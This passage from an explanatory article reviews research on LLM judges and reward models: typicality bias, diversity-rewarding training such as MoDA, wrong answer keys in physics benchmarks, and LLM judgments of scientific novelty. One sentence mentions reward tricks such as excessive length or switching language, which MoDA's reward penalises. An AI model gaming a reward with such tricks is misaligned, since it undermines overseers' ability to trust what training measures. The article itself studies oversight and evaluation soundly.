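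Each model first learned to imitate the references. It then wrote five answers to every instruction and judged all ten pairs itself, using the RefEval prompt. The best and worst answers became a training pair for DPO. For comparison, the researchers repeated this second stage with other sources of preferences. The scores below come from two benchmarks in which a strong LLM judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4's.

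| Training | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| Imitating references only | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Then word overlap with the reference | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| Then judging without a reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Then judging with a reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
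| Then a trained reward model | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

Showing the judge a reference added 2.3 to 5.6 points over judging without one and worked about as well as using a trained reward model. In this stage, rewarding word overlap with the reference did worse than using no reference, so closeness to the reference is a poor target when measured this crudely. The reference-guided judge also helped when the weaker GPT-4o-mini wrote the references, adding 1.8 points on AlpacaEval and 16.6 on Arena-Hard for Llama.

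The researchers report benchmark scores but no measure of diversity. Both benchmarks score the quality of a model's answers, so a model that always proposed smaller portions could do well if it proposed them clearly. RefEval's instruction against going beyond the reference could easily reduce variety. The reference helped Qwen less on creative tasks than on coding and maths, which may indicate a limit. The researchers suspect using references well on open-ended tasks takes more prior training than their Qwen model had. Llama still gained considerably on creative tasks.

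The imitation stage probably makes a model's answers resemble the references before the judge sees them, which would complicate any measurement of the judge's own effect. But the models trained with and without a reference in the judge's prompt both started from the same imitation-trained model, so sampling a hundred answers per instruction from each would show whether the reference-guided judge had narrowed the range of answers further.

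### Typicality bias in people's preferences

A reward model can penalize novelty without seeing any reference or example, because the preferences it learned from may already favour typical text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and write the reward as

reward = true quality + α × ln(probability of the text) + noise

The probability comes from a language model without assistant training. If α is positive, the more predictable of two equally good answers gets the higher reward.

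Zhang and colleagues estimated α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, then tested whether average log-probability per token predicted which answer people rated more helpful. It did, with α at 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5. The odds that people preferred the more predictable answer rose by 42% to 47% for each standard deviation increase in the difference in predictability.

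Where both answers were equally correct, the more predictable one may have been clearer or better organised, which would justify some of the preference. In four further datasets, the preferred answer was the more predictable one in 52% to 62% of pairs, but those pairs weren't matched even for correctness. One of the four, UltraFeedback, contains GPT-4's preferences instead of people's, and its figures of 58% to 60% were similar to the rest.

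A reward model trained to predict such choices will do better if it scores typical text higher. The preference becomes part of the model, so emptying the prompt can't remove it, and it would show up in D(0). Zhang and colleagues also worked out what it does to a model trained with the usual restraint β:

trained probability ∝ (original probability)^γ × exp(true quality / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

When two answers are equally good, they differ only in the first factor. Suppose a familiar answer starts with a probability of 80% and a novel one with 20%. With γ = 2, the odds in favor of the familiar answer rise from 4:1 to 16:1, and the novel answer's probability falls to about 6%. The measured α can't be used directly in this formula because it applies to the average per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole text.

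The bias was observed in the ratings, but its effect on a trained model is derived by assuming that the reward model reproduces those ratings faithfully. Nik Khah and Bahreini found that training on ranked answers did little to change judges' preference for predictable stories, but they tested chat models prompted to act as judges, not reward models.

Further training doesn't always make a model's answers less varied, either. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) trained four small models to imitate people's survey responses and program code. Before training, three of the four repeated themselves 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as the survey respondents, while on the programming tasks some models were more varied than people. With enough human examples, variety moved towards the human level, whether it had started above or below it. But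 training a model to imitate a varied group involves no reward that favours typical answers. Skobelev and colleagues point out that more preference data wouldn't remove a bias in the preferences themselves.

### Rewarding variety along with quality

Prompting may recover some of the lost variety after training. Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers with their probabilities instead of a single answer. In creative writing, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse and recovered about two-thirds of the diversity the model had before assistant training. The method needs no retraining, although less capable models sometimes wrote worse answers.

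Other methods change the training itself. A model can't learn from a good, unusual answer it never samples, so *PRISM* (2026) lets the model sample different kinds of answer on demand, which kept its maths and coding attempts varied during reinforcement learning. DivPO builds preference pairs from rare, good answers and common, poor ones. DARLING multiplies a quality score by a diversity score.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces a method called MoDA, which gives a diversity bonus only to answers that pass a quality threshold. The model answers each prompt six times, each time under a different numbered role such as "You are role 3". A reward model scores the answers, and the threshold depends on how it scored five answers from the original model. In simplified form,

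reward = quality term + (bonus weight × distance to the nearest other answer, if the score passes the threshold) − penalties

The distance is a difference in meaning between two of the six answers. The penalties cover tricks such as excessive length or switching language. For Qwen3-8B without step-by-step thinking, the results were:

| Training | Average distance between answers, four open-ended tests | Accuracy, seven general tests |
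|---|---|---|
| None | 0.164 | 62.9% |
| DARLING, same training data | 0.312 | 57.9% |
| DivPO | 0.271 | 66.2% |
| MoDA | 0.419 | 73.2% |

Both parts of the reward were necessary. Answers were less diverse with the quality term alone than when the researchers only added the numbered roles to the original model's prompt. Diversity was highest with the diversity term alone, but accuracy collapsed when the model used its roles.

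Quality still fell in some settings as variety increased. When the model could think before answering, training made its answers on NoveltyBench, a test of varied responses, three times as far apart in meaning, but their quality score fell from 4.90 to 3.39. On proposals for future scientific papers, MoDA barely increased diversity and slightly lowered quality. Distance in meaning is also an imperfect measure of variety. Asked six times for a well-received book, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* every time. The trained model named six different books, but four had "night" in the title.

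MoDA's threshold depends on a reward model, so any novelty penalty in that model also affects which answers pass. In the worked case, novel answers pass 60% of the time and familiar ones 95%. If only accepted novel answers earn a bonus b, the two kinds have equal average rewards when 0.60 × (1 + b) = 0.95, which makes b about 0.58. A developer would have to know both acceptance rates to choose that value. If the reward model scores every answer of some valid kind below the threshold, a larger bonus doesn't help because those answers never receive it.

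## Overseeing work that goes beyond the reference

In most of the experiments so far, people knew the correct answer or could agree on a good one, so they could tell when a judge had wrongly rejected an answer. But people overseeing capable AI systems increasingly have to check results that nobody has produced before. The only reference may then come from a person who is less accurate than the system, so when the system's answer disagrees with the reference, either could be wrong.

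### Fifty unpublished physics calculations

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, ran into this difficulty with 50 research calculations in theoretical physics. Experts supplied the problems and their own unpublished solutions. Many problems were variations on an expert's recent paper, such as the same calculation in four dimensions instead of five. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less without AI. Five AI agents (models that can search the web and run code) worked on the problems without help. The researchers asked for numerical answers because physicists can write the same formula in many ways, and an LLM judge comparing formulas would add errors.

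OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 final answers right. The researchers had initially marked several more of its answers wrong because they differed from the experts' solutions. After rechecking these cases with the experts, the researchers found subtle mistakes in the human solutions, and each corrected solution agreed with Astra's answer.

An expert who re-examines an answer already knowing the rival one may stop looking for mistakes once the two agree. A fresh derivation by someone who had seen neither answer would be stronger evidence, although an expert is unlikely to arrive at the same multi-digit number through wishful thinking. Two answers can also differ without either being wrong. Two of the prompts left a convention unspecified, so the researchers changed the answer key to accept each convention the agents had used.

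What a mismatch implies about the key depends on who produced the answer. Let p be the probability that the system's answer is right and k the probability that the key is right. If their mistakes are independent, the odds that the key is at fault and not the answer are

p(1 − k) : (1 − p)k

Suppose 92% of the keys are right (an invented figure). Astra's accuracy was 98%, so when one of its answers doesn't match the key, the key is about four times as likely to be wrong as the answer. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash got only 54% of the problems right, so when one of its answers doesn't match, the answer is about nine or ten times as likely to be wrong as the key. The two are equally likely to be wrong when the system's accuracy, p, equals the keys' accuracy, k. A key can therefore be good enough for grading a weak system but a poor reason to reject a stronger system's answer. The formula leaves out cases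 in which both are wrong, and mistakes may not be independent, since people and models both make more of them on hard problems.

### What experts found behind the rejections

Wrong answer keys are common in physics benchmarks. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine 250 questions on which the original graders had rejected GPT-5.6-Sol's answers.

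| Benchmark | Rejections | Faulty question or reference | Correct answer misgraded | Model's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

By this count, the model was at fault in only 5% of cases. The true share is probably higher, because the reviewers blamed the question whenever it was faulty, even if the model had also made a mistake. On HLE-Physics and PHYBench, the researchers also looked only at questions that the model had failed on all five attempts, and a wrong answer key makes repeated failure more likely. Rule-based checkers made most of the grading errors.

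On one UGPhysics question, the model's answer was better than the key's. The question asked whether an underdamped particle on a spring could ever return to its resting position sooner than a critically damped one. The key's answer was no, which is a common misreading of the textbook rule. GPT-5.6-Sol answered yes, and the reviewer agreed, because critical damping is only the fastest way to settle without overshooting. In an HLE-Physics question, the key gave −√2 for a ratio of two quantities that can't be negative, so a reader could have spotted the mistake without solving the problem. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez et al., 2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from the same exam and found an incorrect or unphysical reference answer in 16.

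### Settling a mismatch

These cases suggest a procedure:

1. Treat the mismatch as an open question. Start with cases in which a strong system confidently contradicts the key.
2. Check that the two answers really differ and that the question has only one answer. If it leaves out a necessary assumption, repair the question.
3. Ask someone to derive the answer without seeing the reference or the system's answer.
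4. Find the specific mistake in whichever solution disagrees with the new derivation.
5. Correct the key or confirm the rejection. If the key changes, regrade every answer that the old key affected.

Ansari and colleagues did something like the third step for CritPt, a set of research-level challenges whose official solutions aren't public. Their reviewers had to solve the problems themselves. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on 56 challenges when graded against the reviewers' solutions, before any repairs to the questions. Its published score on the full set of 70 was 32.3%. But the reviewers could use AI tools, so their solutions may share some of the model's mistakes.

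Asking the judge to explain its verdict can't replace a new derivation. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues had LLM judges look for mistakes in step-by-step physics solutions. They gave seven judges a wrong reference answer for 50 error-free solutions and said it was known to be correct. The share of these solutions that the judges flagged was 58 percentage points higher than with the true reference. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the judge placed the supposed mistake at a step within the working. A wrong reference can lead a judge to find a specific fault in sound reasoning, which makes the rejection look better supported than it is.

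Mismatches also reveal only some of the wrong keys. If a system makes the same mistake as the key's author, its answer passes without further review. *Jais 3* (2026), which includes an audit of Arabic benchmarks, acknowledges that checking models' failures can't detect defects in questions that every model appears to answer correctly. Statistical screening can direct the search for wrong keys. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) adapts a method from educational testing to flag suspicious items, and 81% of the flagged items were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. An overseer should still check a small random sample of matching answers using the same procedure as for mismatches.

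### Judging whether research is new

Overseers of AI research systems may also want to know whether an idea is new, and developers often leave that judgment to an LLM. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) tested LLM judgments of research questions in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*. They reconstructed the questions behind published computer science papers and had models propose five alternatives from the same background reading. On 50 samples, two LLM judges and two human experts compared the published paper's question with GPT-5.5's best one and decided which was less obvious.

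| | Chose GPT-5.5's question | Chose the authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |

The experts agreed with each other on only 60% of the pairs, so their judgments aren't a firm standard, but both tended to prefer the authors' questions. The comparison favoured GPT-5.5, since the best of its five questions was compared with a single question from the authors.

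The experts described many of the model's questions as narrow and too closely tied to the background papers. Yet by vector distance, the authors' questions were slightly closer to those papers than the models' questions were. Vector distance was therefore a poor measure of novelty here, and it may mislead experiments that define originality as distance from a reference set. When Gemini was given a more specific prompt, to rate how closely each question was tied to a single source, it did score the models' questions as narrower.

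Other LLM reviewers differ widely in how readily they call work novel. The peer-review benchmark *PRISM* (not the training method of the same name) compares five LLM review systems with human reviews of 600 machine learning papers. When reviews commented on a paper's novelty, SEA called the contribution novel 83% of the time, human reviewers 62%, and DeepReview 41%. These figures are rough, because when researchers checked the statements that the benchmark had extracted as novelty claims, only 42% were valid.

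An LLM judge can give convincing reasons and still misjudge novelty. *Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) introduced RINoBench, a set of 1,381 research ideas from conference submissions that expert reviewers had scored for novelty. LLMs gave reasons that closely resembled the reviewers', but their scores on a five-point scale diverged significantly from the human scores. Some of the resemblance may come from shared style, since an LLM had merged the reviewers' comments into the text used for comparison and an LLM also rated the match.

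Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, found that a judge's verdict can depend on one sentence in the prompt. They took ideas whose originality most conference reviewers had praised and none had disputed, and paired them with ideas that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in a single attempt. One prompt told the judge that reviewers had found one of the two ideas novel and the other not. Without that sentence, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 52.6 percentage points, to below 50%, and its verdict changed on 55.8% of the pairs.

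Adding related papers to the prompt helped some judges, but it could also cause something like a novelty penalty. In one case, a judge agreed with the reviewers that an idea combining two concepts was novel. After seeing papers that presented each concept separately, it dismissed the idea as "a direct combination of existing ingredients". In another, a judge had correctly recognised a routine combination but called it novel when the retrieved papers didn't contain the whole idea. These examples come from ten cases that Sternlicht and colleagues picked because the papers turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, so they don't show how often either error occurs.

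### Novelty and validity need separate verdicts

The excessive credit for GPT-5.5's questions does not rule out a novelty penalty, because a judge recognises novelty by comparing an idea with earlier work but accepts a valid answer by comparing it with the requirements of the task. A judge can work out that holding the long break before lunch would reduce waste without knowing whether another school has tried it. It can also call the proposal highly original and still reject it because the reference is about portion sizes. None of these four studies measures the novelty penalty D.

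The two errors can occur together. When a judge chose GPT-5.5's question, it rejected the authors' question, which the experts usually considered less obvious. The judge gave GPT-5.5's question too much credit for novelty and, by comparison, gave the authors' question too little.

### The price of a looser reference

An overseer worried about false rejections can tell the judge to rely less on the reference. *PhysElite* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad-level physics, does this only for the method. It grades each step of a model's own derivation without requiring the steps to follow the reference, but the final answer must still be equivalent to the reference answer. This protects unusual methods as long as the reference answer is right.

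Removing the reference altogether lets more mistakes through. In the experiment by Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, eight judges had an average balanced accuracy of 0.637 without the answer and 0.796 when they were given a correct answer and told to trust it. Knowing the answer helped them catch 30 percentage points more of the solutions with wrong conclusions, but there was no sign that it helped with the 24 solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

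Such mistakes can look credible. In one *TheoPhysEval* problem, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 took formulas for five dimensions from a published paper and used them in four dimensions. A judge that compared the formulas with the paper would find that they matched.

As an invented example, suppose a system produces 1,000 answers, of which 900 are valid. A strict judge rejects 12% of the valid answers and accepts 5% of the invalid ones. With a looser prompt, the judge rejects 5% of the valid answers and accepts 20% of the invalid ones.

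| Approach | Valid answers rejected | Invalid answers accepted | Expert checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict judge | 108 | 5 | 0 |
| Looser judge | 45 | 20 | 0 |
| Strict judge, with experts checking every rejection | 0 | 5 | 203 |

The looser prompt saves 63 valid answers from rejection but admits 15 more invalid ones, so it is worth using only if a false acceptance does less than 4.2 times as much harm as a false rejection. If only half of the answers were valid, it would save 35 and admit 75 more invalid ones, and the limit would fall to about 0.47 times. The right choice therefore depends on how many of the system's answers are valid and what happens to accepted work. A school can try a bad canteen proposal and drop it, but engineers may be unable to undo a mistake in a bridge's load calculation.

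Keeping the strict judge and having experts check its rejections avoids much of this trade-off. In the last row, which assumes that the experts make no mistakes, the reference determines only which answers they check. Experts can manage this for 50 physics calculations, but hardly for the thousands of verdicts in a training run.

### Checks that don't compare answers with a reference

Some checks can accept an answer however little it resembles earlier solutions:

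| Check | Where it is available | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Mathematics, and programs with a precise specification | A formal statement that differs from the intended problem |
| Execution | Code, simulations and plans that are cheap to try | Faults that the tests don't trigger |
| Independent derivation | Problems with one answer and a second capable solver | Mistakes that both solvers make |
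| Expert review | Most fields, if enough experts have time | Subtle errors, and questions on which experts disagree |

A person or a model writes a formal proof in a language such as Lean, and a program checks every step, accepting any valid argument. Chandra and colleagues cite formally proved AI solutions to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, and to a well-known conjecture about percolation. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant. In physics, much of the work is choosing a theory and a question before there is anything definite to calculate, and a formal proof can't check whether those choices were good.

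Running a program shows whether it passes its tests, no matter how it was written. But weak tests let mistakes through. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites work in which extra tests exposed incorrect software fixes that the benchmark SWE-Bench had accepted. Tests can also be too strict, as many of the model-written checkers in *VerifierBench* were. The school could run its own test by moving the long break for a month and weighing the bins.

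An independent derivation needs a second solver good enough to get the answer. Other models are easy to ask, but they may make the same mistake. Without web access, three of the five agents in *TheoPhysEval* calculated lengths for a problem that required areas, so a majority vote would have picked the wrong method.

Expert review is the most widely applicable check and the only one in the table that can assess whether a research question is worth asking. It is also slow and imperfect. In Ansari and colleagues' audit, two reviewers gave different causes for 56 of 196 rejections, though they disagreed in only 22 cases about whether the model was at fault. In a pilot by Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained a mistake but only 43% of the time on exactly where it was. A computer science professor took about five hours to compare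 30 pairs of research ideas for Sternlicht and colleagues.
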